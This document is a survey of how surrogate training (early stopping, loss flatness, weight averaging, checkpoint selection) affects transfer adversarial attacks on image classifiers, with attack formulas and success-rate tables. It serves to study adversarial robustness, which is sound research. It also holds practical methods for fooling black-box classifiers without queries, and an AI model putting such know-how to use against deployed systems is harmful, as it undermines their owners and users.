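# Early stopping, loss flatness and weight averaging in surrogate models for transfer attacks

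## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and loss landscapes

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to see, yet it causes far more errors than much larger random noise, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). An image crafted against one classifier often causes errors in others, even those with a different architecture. This property is called transferability, and a transfer attack exploits it. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, uses it to find small changes that cause errors, and then submits the altered image to the target, a model whose internals they have never seen.

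The success of a transfer attack depends on the algorithm that alters the image and on the surrogate it runs on. Research focused mostly on the algorithm, and the usual surrogate was an ordinary, fully trained network. As late as 2023, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon noted in *Going Further* that surrogate training had received little attention. This training matters a good deal. Copies of a network saved partway through training, networks trained to sit in flat regions of the loss, and collections of weights sampled around a trained network can all make better surrogates than the finished network. Researchers still disagree about why, and their explanations draw on the geometry of the loss and on a theory of which patterns a network learns from its data.

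### What the attacker can and cannot do

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the loss, the number that measures how wrong the prediction is. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but can estimate the target's gradients by sending it many images and reading the labels or class probabilities it returns. The other option is to rely on transfer, which needs no queries. The owner of a real system may hide its outputs or cap the number of requests, which leaves only transfer.

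Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, used the strict version of this setting, in which the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights of the target and sees none of its outputs. Later experiments on surrogate training mostly do the same, but they allow the surrogate to train on the same images as the target. Gubri and colleagues state this assumption and note that related work shares it. Outsiders rarely have a company's private training set, so success rates measured with shared data probably overstate how often their attacks would succeed.

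The ban on queries also applies to researchers when they choose a checkpoint. A researcher who tried 150 checkpoints on the target and reported the best would in effect have queried the target 150 times. Gubri and colleagues avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of models and images before testing it on their ten targets. The attacks are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

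### The iterative sign-gradient attack

Write L(x; y, w) for the loss of a network with weights w on an image x whose true label is y. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ with the highest loss they can reach while no pixel value moves by more than ε:

maximize L(x′; y, w) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression on the right is the largest change in any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

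The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x; y, w))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. Taking its sign discards the magnitudes, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient goes to the edge of its budget. This would be the best possible move if the loss were linear over that distance. It usually is not, and Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient at each one:

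x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ; y, w)) )

Here α is the step size and Clip is the projection step, which moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit and keeps all values within the valid range. The method is known as I-FGSM (iterative FGSM) or BIM (basic iterative method). In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues run it with ε = 4/255 and 50 steps of size ε/10. Without projection, these steps could change a pixel by up to 5ε. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that T steps of size ε/T need no projection to enforce the ε limit, because they cannot exceed it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), another common name, refers to the clipped procedure started from a random point within the ε limit.

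The success rate is the share of altered images that the target misclassifies, counting only images it classified correctly before they were altered. *LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) started from 2,000 photographs that all eight of its targets classified correctly, drawn from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Miller and Vosoughi instead report the target's remaining accuracy on the full validation set, with ε = 0.05, about three times the 4/255 budget, so their figures can't be compared directly with those of Gubri and colleagues.

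Fooling the surrogate itself is easy. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, crafted examples on the network Inception v3 with a budget of 15/255 and then tried them on a related network, Inception v4:

| Attack run on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v3 | Success on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 64.6% | 23.5% |
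| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.8% |
| I-FGSM with DI | 99.9% | 35.5% |
| I-FGSM with MI | 99.9% | 36.6% |
| I-FGSM with MI and DI | 99.9% | 63.9% |

Iterating makes the attack nearly perfect on the surrogate and worse on the other network. Xie and colleagues describe this as overfitting, in which the repeated steps climb to a local peak of the loss that is specific to the surrogate's weights. The two add-ons in the table are meant to prevent this. Momentum (MI), which Dong, Liao and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum of past ones, each normalized to the same size. Random input resizing (DI, for "diverse inputs") resizes and pads the image at random, with a set probability, before each gradient computation.

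Neither helps in every setting. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input transformations, especially resizing, can hurt transfer when the surrogate is itself robust to adversarial examples. Results also vary between papers. For plain I-FGSM on the same two architectures, Dong and colleagues measured 22.8%, while Xie and colleagues measured 14.8%. Differences in image selection and attack settings presumably explain the gap, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers.

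### Training, weight space and input space

Training lowers the same loss, averaged over many images, by changing the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch B of training images, averages their gradients with respect to the weights, and takes a step downhill:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇_w L(xᵢ; yᵢ, wₖ), summed over the images i in B

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and one pass through the training set is an epoch. Under step decay, the learning rate stays constant for many epochs and then drops abruptly. In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues train ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color images in ten classes. They start with a learning rate of 0.1 and divide it by ten at epochs 50 and 100. Checkpoints from epochs 49 and 54 are therefore close in time, but SGD reached them with steps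 of very different length. On ImageNet, they train for 90 epochs and cut the rate at epochs 30 and 60.

The meaning of "fully trained" varies slightly between papers. Gubri and colleagues use it for the last checkpoint of the training schedule. Miller and Vosoughi use it for the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out images, which fell between epochs 80 and 89 in their runs. They call any earlier checkpoint with a higher held-out loss undertrained.

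Training and attacking both follow gradients of L, but in different spaces. Each setting of a ResNet-50's more than 20 million weights is a point in weight space, and each CIFAR-10 image, with 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, is a point in a 3,072-dimensional input space. SGD changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed training images, while I-FGSM changes an image to raise the loss of a fixed network. Each space therefore has its own loss landscape. In principle, a network can lie in a broad, flat region of weight space and still have a loss that changes sharply when the image changes. Part of the dispute over surrogates is about how far smoothness in one space leads to smoothness in the other.

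Flatness and sharpness are properties of the landscape in weight space. With L(w) for the average training loss, the sharpness at w within radius ρ is the largest rise in loss that any displacement v of the weights up to that length can produce:

sharpness(w) = max L(w + v) − L(w), over all v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) used a rescaled version of this definition, with a box in place of the ball, to study why networks trained on very large batches do worse on new images. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) turned the definition into a training method, SAM, that keeps the loss low throughout the neighborhood.

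Nobody can exhaustively search a ball in 20 million dimensions, so researchers often measure the curvature of the loss at its center instead. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Near a minimum, the first derivatives are almost zero, so a small displacement v raises the loss by about ½vᵀHv. This approximation leads to two summary measures of curvature.

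- Worst case: the steepest displacement of length ρ lies along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue λₘₐₓ, and it raises the loss by about ½ρ²λₘₐₓ.
- Average: over all directions of length ρ, the mean rise is about ρ²·tr(H)/(2m), where m is the number of weights and the trace tr(H) is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Writing out H for a ResNet-50 would take hundreds of trillions of entries. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by computing only products of H with vectors, each of which takes about as much compute as one ordinary gradient. Repeated multiplication finds the largest eigenvalue, and averaging vᵀHv over suitably scaled random vectors v estimates the trace. Yao and colleagues warn that the top eigenvalues may not represent the whole landscape. Keskar and colleagues had already seen why. Around their sharp minima, the loss rose steeply only in a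 small subspace, perhaps 5% of the dimensions, and was fairly flat in most other directions. Gubri and colleagues therefore track both the largest eigenvalue and the trace at every epoch. Both measure curvature only at the center of the neighborhood, so if ρ is large, they can miss steep walls farther out.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is a way to reach flatter weights without measuring sharpness at all. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues introduced it in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018). They continue training from a partly or fully trained network at a constant or cyclical learning rate, save the weights at regular intervals, and take the mean of the K saved vectors:

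w_SWA = (1/K) · (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Averaging weights rather than predictions produces a single network, which takes no more computation to run or attack than any other. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal signals using stored statistics, and these statistics must be recomputed for the averaged weights with another pass over the training data. Izmailov and colleagues found that SGD at such learning rates moves around the edge of a region of good weights, and that the average falls nearer the middle. The average stays in the same basin as the SGD solution but in a flatter part, often with slightly higher training loss and lower test error.

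Studies use the same name for surrogates made by averaging different sets of weights. *Going Further* averages the weights from the last quarter of a standard training run, while *LGV* averages weights collected during extra epochs at a high constant learning rate.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and with δ ranging over the allowed perturbations, the definitions are as follows.

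- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ β for some β > 0.
- It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation of each image: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- A useful feature is non-robust if no γ ≥ 0 satisfies the second condition.

Suppose that several thousand scattered pixels are on average 0.01 brighter than usual in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs. Their sum could predict the label very well. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255, about 0.016, can reverse the whole pattern without visibly changing the picture. Changes that small would not alter the shape of the ears. Ordinary training selects features only for their usefulness, so a network will use both brittle features like the pixel pattern and robust ones like ear shape. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial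 examples, discourages it from relying on the brittle features.

To separate the two, Ilyas and colleagues built altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, four of which later work on surrogates reuses. To make D_R, they paired each training image with an unrelated starting image, which they adjusted until its activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. They then gave it the original's label. Since the starting image has no connection with the label, the features that still predict the label should mostly be the ones the robust network uses. A new network trained on D_R with standard training was substantially robust to attack. They made D_NR the same way but with an ordinary network instead of the robust one, and training on it gave good accuracy with almost no robustness.

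The other two sets look mislabeled to a person, who might see a dog labeled "cat". To make each example, the researchers chose a class t, perturbed an image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as t, and labeled it t. In D_rand, t is random, so robust features carry almost no information about the new label. In D_det, a fixed rule assigns t from the true class, so robust features predict the new label but give the wrong class on normal test images. Networks trained on D_rand and D_det still classified 63.3% and 43.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

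Despite its name, D_NR can contain robust features, because it keeps whatever features an ordinary network uses. D_rand and D_det isolate non-robust features better, though Ilyas and colleagues cite a finding by Gabriel Goh that a little robust information leaks into D_rand as well. An experiment that relies on D_NR alone to represent non-robust features therefore gives weaker evidence than one that also uses D_det.

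Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer with the same theory. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses such a feature for the surrogate also reverses it for the target. In support, they trained five architectures on a D_det-style set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this set.

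The theory does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that use no non-robust features, and those did not transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, which is a stricter test than accuracy on a single labeling task.

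### The problem with the last checkpoint

In *Going Further*, adversarial examples crafted on the last CIFAR-10 checkpoint fooled the targets 56.06% of the time, compared with 70.16% for those crafted on the checkpoint from epoch 54. Yet the last checkpoint should be a good surrogate according to Ilyas and colleagues' account of transfer. It classifies clean images better than earlier checkpoints and has had the longest time to learn the predictive patterns in the data. The target, fully trained on the same images, has presumably learned many of the same patterns.

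Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, argue that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later, and that the robust ones transfer better. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that attacks transfer because models share non-robust features, unless the ones learned late are less widely shared. Gubri and colleagues reject the feature-based explanation and look at weight space instead, where they find that SGD settles into sharp holes in the loss in its final epochs.

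## What happens to transfer as a surrogate trains

As a surrogate trains, its adversarial examples transfer better for a while and then worse, even though its accuracy on clean images keeps improving. Researchers agree on this pattern but disagree about its cause. The drop in transfer ranges from zero to about 30 percentage points, depending on the dataset, the architecture and the perturbation budget.

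### Undertrained surrogates on CIFAR-10

In 2020, Miller and Vosoughi trained five convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10: ResNet18, SENet18, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet and DenseNet121. They trained each surrogate for 90 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 30 and 60, and saved the weights after every epoch. They call a checkpoint "undertrained" only if it comes before the point of lowest held-out loss. That loss can rise again if training goes on too long, and they expected overfitted networks to make poor surrogates.

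The first experiment used every third checkpoint of one ResNet18 to attack every third checkpoint of another, trained separately. Examples made on surrogate checkpoints from roughly epochs 20 to 40 transferred best to nearly every target checkpoint, early or late. The advantage therefore comes from the surrogate itself and not from the two networks being at the same stage of training.

The main experiment used fully trained targets of all five architectures. With ε = 0.05 and 20 steps of 0.005, examples crafted on the ResNet18 surrogate left the targets with these accuracies:

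| Target | I-FGSM, best intermediate epoch | I-FGSM, fully trained | MI-FGSM, best intermediate epoch | MI-FGSM, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.20% | 22.40% | 2.23% | 15.63% |
| SENet18 | 2.79% | 24.43% | 2.23% | 16.00% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.79% | 22.36% | 2.74% | 18.76% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.61% | 35.42% | 5.62% | 26.64% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.13% | 21.60% | 2.24% | 15.87% |

Without an attack, the targets classify 94% to 96% of the images correctly, and random guessing would score 10%. Changing the checkpoint also lowered the targets' accuracy more than using a better attack algorithm did. The strongest query-free method of the time, the Intermediate Level Attack, takes an existing adversarial example and amplifies its effect on one internal layer of the surrogate. It left the targets with 9% to 17% accuracy when run on the fully trained ResNet18, several times their accuracy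 under plain I-FGSM run on the better checkpoint.

Miller and Vosoughi found the best epoch by looking at results on the targets, so the figures for intermediate epochs are a best case. This probably matters little, since the sampling error with 10,000 test images is under half a percentage point and the I-FGSM gaps are 19 points or more. Their fully trained surrogates might also have been unusually bad, so they ran the same attacks on networks that another research group had trained and released. With I-FGSM, the released ResNet18 left the other targets with 27% to 43% accuracy, so it was no better a surrogate than their own.

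Adversarial examples from an intermediate checkpoint of the ResNet18 surrogate transferred better than those from the final one for batch sizes from 32 to 512, for several learning rates, and for SGD without momentum. Across the learning rates, the best epoch fell between 30 and 35 or between 60 and 65, shortly after a cut in the learning rate. The effect was much weaker with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It disappeared when adversarial training had made both the surrogate and the target robust, but an intermediate checkpoint still did better in networks that adversarial training had failed to make robust to iterative attacks, as Vivek and colleagues had noticed in 2018.

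### The same test on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Miller and Vosoughi used the same five architectures and budget, and reported results for MI-FGSM, the attack with momentum. Each cell below gives the target's accuracy in percent, first when the attack uses the surrogate from its best intermediate epoch, then when it uses the fully trained surrogate.

| Surrogate | ResNet18 target | SENet18 target | MobileNetV2 target | GoogLeNet target | DenseNet121 target |
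|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.1 / 4.4 | 2.3 / 5.5 | 11.6 / 15.6 | 18.3 / 24.1 | 12.6 / 15.1 |
| SENet18 | 4.5 / 8.5 | 2.5 / 5.6 | 14.6 / 18.0 | 21.9 / 28.2 | 15.8 / 19.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.1 / 20.9 | 20.6 / 21.0 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 33.6 / 34.3 | 31.5 / 29.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 12.3 / 19.6 | 14.1 / 21.6 | 15.4 / 21.8 | 10.1 / 18.1 | 19.5 / 25.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 5.3 / 17.1 | 6.0 / 18.1 | 11.3 / 21.3 | 18.2 / 30.7 | 2.6 / 8.5 |

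Four of the surrogates transfer better to every target when undertrained. The target's accuracy under attack is 17% to 70% lower with the earlier checkpoint than with the fully trained one. The exception is MobileNetV2, whose fully trained version does slightly better against three of the five targets. It also showed the weakest effect on CIFAR-10. Miller and Vosoughi attribute this to its loss curvature, which does not dip partway through training as it does in the other architectures.

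Earlier evaluations of robustness had assumed that the worst black-box attacker trains a surrogate with the target's own architecture and training procedure. Miller and Vosoughi conclude that this underestimates the risk, because an undertrained surrogate can do more damage even with a different architecture. Their CIFAR-10 results support this conclusion, but their ImageNet results support it less, and there knowing the target's architecture can still help an attacker more than finding the right checkpoint. SENet18 is the only ImageNet target on which an undertrained surrogate of another architecture (ResNet18, which leaves 2.3%) does more damage than a fully trained surrogate of the same architecture (5.6%). The two are nearly level for GoogLeNet. For MobileNetV2, the fully trained surrogate of the same architecture leaves 4.6%, while the best undertrained surrogate of another architecture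 leaves 11.3%.

### The epoch curves

Benz and colleagues theorized that networks learn robust features first, so they expected early stopping to improve transfer. To test this, they attacked five black-box models, using a ResNet18 at different epochs of its training as the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, transfer rose very sharply over the first epochs and then declined gradually. A ResNet18 trained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern. They present these results only as curves, so it is hard to compare the size of the decline with other work.

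Gubri and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with more targets and a smaller budget, 4/255. They ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 at every epoch and tested the examples on ten fully trained targets per dataset. The CIFAR-10 targets included other ResNets, DenseNets, VGG networks and an Inception v3. They trained three surrogates from different random seeds, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on the seed. The examples transferred best when the surrogate was about one third or two thirds of the way through training.

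Their CIFAR-10 curve is less smooth than the rise and slow decline that Benz and colleagues describe. Transfer levels off during the first 50 epochs, then jumps when the learning rate drops at epoch 50 and again at epoch 100, decaying after each jump. Each of the ten targets was most vulnerable to attacks made with a checkpoint from epochs 51 to 55, just after the first drop.

Attacks from the early checkpoint succeeded 70.2% of the time on average across the ten CIFAR-10 targets, 14 points more than attacks from the last checkpoint (56.1%). Elsewhere in the paper, Gubri and colleagues report 67.7% and 56.6%, an 11-point gain, presumably from different runs. Success rose most against the targets that were hardest to fool. It rose from 27.8% to 45.5% against VGG13, but only from 81.2% to 87.8% against an independently trained ResNet-50, which has the same architecture as the surrogate.

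On ImageNet, the same procedure raised the average only from 17.8% to 20.0%. A smaller surrogate, ResNet-18, gained even less, from 13.3% to 14.5%.

### Why the gain on ImageNet is so small

One possible reason is that 4/255 is too tight a budget on ImageNet for any ordinary surrogate to do well. If most examples fail anyway, a better checkpoint has little room to show its advantage. Gubri and colleagues also tested budgets of half and double the size, and their results for individual targets give these average success rates:

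| Dataset | ε | Last checkpoint | Early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (nine targets) | 2/255 | 26.8% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (nine targets) | 4/255 | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (nine targets) | 8/255 | 84.4% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (ten targets) | 2/255 | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet (ten targets) | 4/255 | 17.7% | 19.8% |
| ImageNet (ten targets) | 8/255 | 35.4% | 38.2% |

Halving the budget ε on CIFAR-10 cuts the gain from about 14 points to 3, but doubling it on ImageNet raises the gain only from 2 points to 3. Early stopping still helps more on CIFAR-10 when the targets compared are about equally easy to fool. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, it lifts success against Inception v3 from 49.4% to 66.8%. On ImageNet with 8/255, it lifts success against ResNeXt-50, a relative of the surrogate, from 51.1% to 54.6%. Few examples from any checkpoint fool the two vision transformers among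 the ImageNet targets, but leaving them out raises the average gain at 4/255 only from 2.1 to 2.6 points.

The length of training is a more promising explanation. The surrogate trains for another 96 epochs after its best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 but only 24 on ImageNet, so its transfer has less time to get worse on ImageNet. ImageNet also has 1.2 million training images against 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 can't fit them all as closely in 90 epochs. If transfer falls because the surrogate adapts too closely to its training data, it should fall less on ImageNet. A much longer ImageNet run would test this, since transfer should then fall further, but Gubri and colleagues did not try one.

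Training length does not fully explain the difference either, because Miller and Vosoughi also trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet and some of their gains were large. Their undertrained DenseNet121 cut the accuracy of the ResNet18 target from 17.1% to 5.3%, a gain of nearly 12 points. Compared with the other study, they used a budget about three times as large, an attack with momentum, and an initial learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Architecture also matters, since DenseNet121 gained far more than ResNet18 under identical settings in their experiments. The two-point figure therefore describes one ResNet-50 with one training recipe, not the value of early stopping on ImageNet in general.

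### Choosing a checkpoint without querying the target

An attacker who cannot query the target usually chooses a checkpoint by training or downloading a few other models, attacking them with examples made on each saved checkpoint, and keeping the checkpoint whose examples fool them most often. This works only if the best epoch is about the same for different targets. Miller and Vosoughi found this to be true for every attack they tried except Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), which pushes the surrogate's internal features away from those of the original image.

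Using this method, Gubri and colleagues chose epoch 54 on CIFAR-10, where the best epoch for each of the ten real targets was between 51 and 55. On ImageNet they chose epoch 66, but the best epoch varied more between targets. It was 31 or 35 for some, after the first learning-rate drop, and 62 or 67 for others, after the second. Even so, at 4/255 the checkpoint from epoch 66 beat the last one against nine of the ten targets. The exception was a vision transformer.

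These tests may make the choice look somewhat easier than it is in practice. The validation models were different networks from the targets, but mostly from the same families: ResNets, DenseNets, VGG networks and, on ImageNet, vision transformers. An attacker facing an unfamiliar type of model would have less reason to trust the result.

A rougher method needs no validation models. In both studies, the best checkpoints mostly come within about five epochs of a sharp cut in the learning rate, so an attacker could stop training there. This would also save computation, as Gubri and colleagues report that the early-stopped surrogate needs 36% of the computation of full training on CIFAR-10 and 77% on ImageNet. However, the method doesn't provide a stopping point if the learning rate declines smoothly, as it does in many current training recipes.

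### Ranking checkpoints by overfitting

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, choose checkpoints from the surrogate's own accuracy. They take the gap between training accuracy and validation accuracy as a sign of overfitting, and give checkpoint t the weight

pₜ = exp(−k · gapₜ) / Σₛ exp(−k · gapₛ), summed over all saved checkpoints s

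Weighting checkpoints only by how small their gap is would also favor networks that have barely learned anything, so the method first discards every checkpoint whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value. It then takes the remaining checkpoints in order of weight until their combined weight reaches 98% of the total. With k = 1, about 40 of 100 checkpoints carry nearly all the weight. This is possible only if the gap is measured in percentage points, so that each additional point divides a checkpoint's weight by about 2.7.

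At every step of I-FGSM, the attack averages the gradients of all the selected checkpoints and moves the image along the sign of the average. With a ResNet-18 surrogate on ImageNet and a large budget of 16/255, Li and colleagues reached an average success rate of 89.1% against four convolutional targets, compared with 80.8% when they drew the checkpoints uniformly at random.

Li and colleagues found that adding the most overfitted checkpoints to the set lowered the attack's success, even though enlarging the set usually helps an attack of this kind by making the average depend less on the quirks of any one network. They also compared their checkpoints on CIFAR-10 with a set of 40 well-trained networks, ten from each of four architectures. The success rate was 98.2% with the well-trained networks and 99.9% with the checkpoints of a single ResNet-18. Both rates are so close to 100% that the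 difference is weak evidence of how the two sets would compare on a harder test.

Li and colleagues' results indirectly support the older finding, since they averaged many checkpoints and did not compare one early checkpoint with the last. The same limitation applies to their results with other training recipes, where their method reached 98.3% on CIFAR-10 with Adam and 99.8% with a smoothly declining learning rate. The Adam result does not contradict Miller and Vosoughi, who found little benefit from early stopping with Adam, because there is no fully trained Adam surrogate to compare it with.

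The earlier experiments all assumed that the attacker has the target's training images. Li and colleagues relaxed this assumption by training the surrogate on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and the targets on the other 45,000, and their attack still fooled the targets 98.4% of the time. With a surrogate trained on similar pictures from ImageNet, the rate was 98.2%. Their perturbation budget of 16/255 was four times the one Gubri and colleagues used, so it remains open whether smaller perturbations would still transfer when the surrogate and target are trained on different images.

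The choice of checkpoint may also affect how researchers rank attack algorithms. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort more than a hundred transfer attacks into six categories, none defined by how the surrogate was trained, and by default craft the examples on a single ResNet-50. In their benchmark, momentum raises the average success rate of I-FGSM from 27.7% to 38.3%. Miller and Vosoughi found a similar advantage on their fully trained ResNet18, where momentum lowered the targets' accuracy by a further 4 to 9 points, but the advantage almost disappeared on the best intermediate checkpoint of the same network. Momentum still helped with their other four architectures, but in some cases part of an attack algorithm's apparent benefit may come from compensating for a poor surrogate.

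## The view that late training adds features that transfer badly

The most common explanation for the late decline in transfer is that a network first learns robust features, which other networks probably share, and later adds non-robust ones, many of which are specific to that network. On this view, an attack on the final checkpoint uses much of its perturbation budget on patterns that don't affect the target's predictions. Benz and colleagues, Vikram Nitin, and Chaoning Zhang and colleagues all argued for this explanation around 2021. Two years later, Gubri and colleagues still described it as the commonly accepted hypothesis, though they reject it because of their own experiments on robust and non-robust training sets.

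The view claims both that a surrogate model learns new features late in training and that these features transfer badly. Either claim could be true without the other, and most of the experiments provide evidence about only one of them.

### Why non-robust features can both help and harm transfer

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because networks share non-robust features. If so, a surrogate that learns more of these features should produce attacks that transfer better. It also seems odd that an attack could exploit robust features, since a small perturbation does not reverse them.

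Attacks on robust features are possible because, as Gubri and colleagues note, a feature that withstands perturbations of one size can fail against larger ones, or against perturbations measured with a different norm. Suppose that a pattern of pixels is on average 0.05 brighter than usual in photographs of cats and 0.05 darker in photographs of dogs. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 4/255, about 0.016, can only weaken this pattern, but one with a limit of 16/255, about 0.063, can reverse it.

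In *Early Stop and Adversarial Training Yield Better Surrogate Model* (2021), Zhang and colleagues address the conflict with Ilyas and colleagues by proposing that only "very non-robust features" harm transfer. Many networks could share moderately brittle patterns, which would explain the results of Ilyas and colleagues, but differ in their most brittle ones. Early stopping would then help by ending training before the network learns many of the most brittle patterns, and light adversarial training would help by removing them.

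Some simple algebra shows how such features could take over an attack. To first order, a perturbation of up to ε per pixel can change a feature f by at most

ε · ‖∇ₓf‖₁

where ‖∇ₓf‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the feature's gradient over all pixels. Features have a variance of one, so a change of about 1 is roughly enough to reverse a typical value. A feature that reverses at ε = 1/255 must therefore have a gradient of about 255 on this measure, while one that holds out until 16/255 has a gradient of only about 16. The loss gradient that I-FGSM follows is a weighted sum of these feature gradients. If a brittle feature and a robust one have equal weight in the prediction, the brittle one contributes far more to the sum and largely decides the sign at each pixel. The surrogate may still use its robust features to classify images, but they have little influence on the perturbation.

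The best evidence that brittle features differ between networks comes from Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). They perturbed images to change the activations in a surrogate's second-to-last layer, then measured how similarly the same images changed that layer in other networks. Little of the effect carried over from one ordinary network to another. When the surrogate was slightly robust, having been adversarially trained with very small perturbations, the effect carried over to every ordinary network they tested. More robust surrogates did worse again. Springer and colleagues suggest that a highly robust network does not use many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets use. Because transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases, the results fit the idea of very non-robust features better than the simpler claim that robust features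 transfer best. If that claim were right, more robustness would always help.

Attacks on robust features may also not be fully separable from attacks on non-robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that non-robust features usually respond to small patterns entangled with larger, robust ones. A perturbation aimed at a robust pattern would then also disturb the small patterns inside it, and could fool a target model that relies on them.

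Nobody has set a threshold for how non-robust a feature must be to count as "very" non-robust, and this is the idea's weak point. If researchers identify very non-robust features only by their failure to transfer, the explanation is circular. To avoid this, they would have to measure how small a perturbation reverses each feature and then check separately how many networks use it.

### Local input gradient similarity

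Benz and colleagues wanted to track how robust a network's features are during training, separately from how accurate it is. Accuracy under attack mixes the two, because it can be low either when the network has learned very little or when it has learned a lot of brittle features. They therefore use clean accuracy to measure how many useful features a network has, and propose local input gradient similarity (LIGS) to measure what proportion of them are robust:

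LIGS = E[ g(x) · g(x + ν) / ( ‖g(x)‖₂ · ‖g(x + ν)‖₂ ) ], where g(x) = ∇ₓL(x; y, w)

LIGS is the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a noisy copy, averaged over many images. The noise ν is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it typically changes a pixel by two or three of the 255 brightness steps. A LIGS of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, as they would if the loss were linear nearby. A LIGS near 0 means the gradient at the image gives almost no information about its direction a short distance away.

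Benz and colleagues chose LIGS because earlier work had linked robustness to local linearity, and they tested that link. A ResNet-18 trained on D_R, the robust version of CIFAR-10, had a LIGS above 0.9, while one trained on the non-robust D_rand ended with a very low value. Training on D_NR, which contains both kinds of feature, gave a value in between. When they added LIGS to the training objective to raise it, accuracy under attack rose by a large margin and clean accuracy changed little.

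LIGS fell during standard training for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10, it also fell when Benz and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise or with FGSM or PGD perturbations. They conclude that the network relies more and more on non-robust features as it trains. But LIGS stayed close to 1 throughout adversarial training. If this means that a robust surrogate never comes to rely on non-robust features, it would explain why Miller and Vosoughi found no benefit from early stopping when both networks were robust.

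However, a high LIGS does not guarantee robust features. Consider a linear classifier that adds up several thousand faint pixel differences, each of which an attacker can reverse with a budget of 4/255. If a is the vector of its pixel weights, the gradient of its logistic loss is

∇ₓL = −y · a / (1 + exp(y · a·x))

For a given label, this gradient points in the same direction at every image, and only its length changes. LIGS is therefore exactly 1, even though the classifier's only feature is entirely non-robust.

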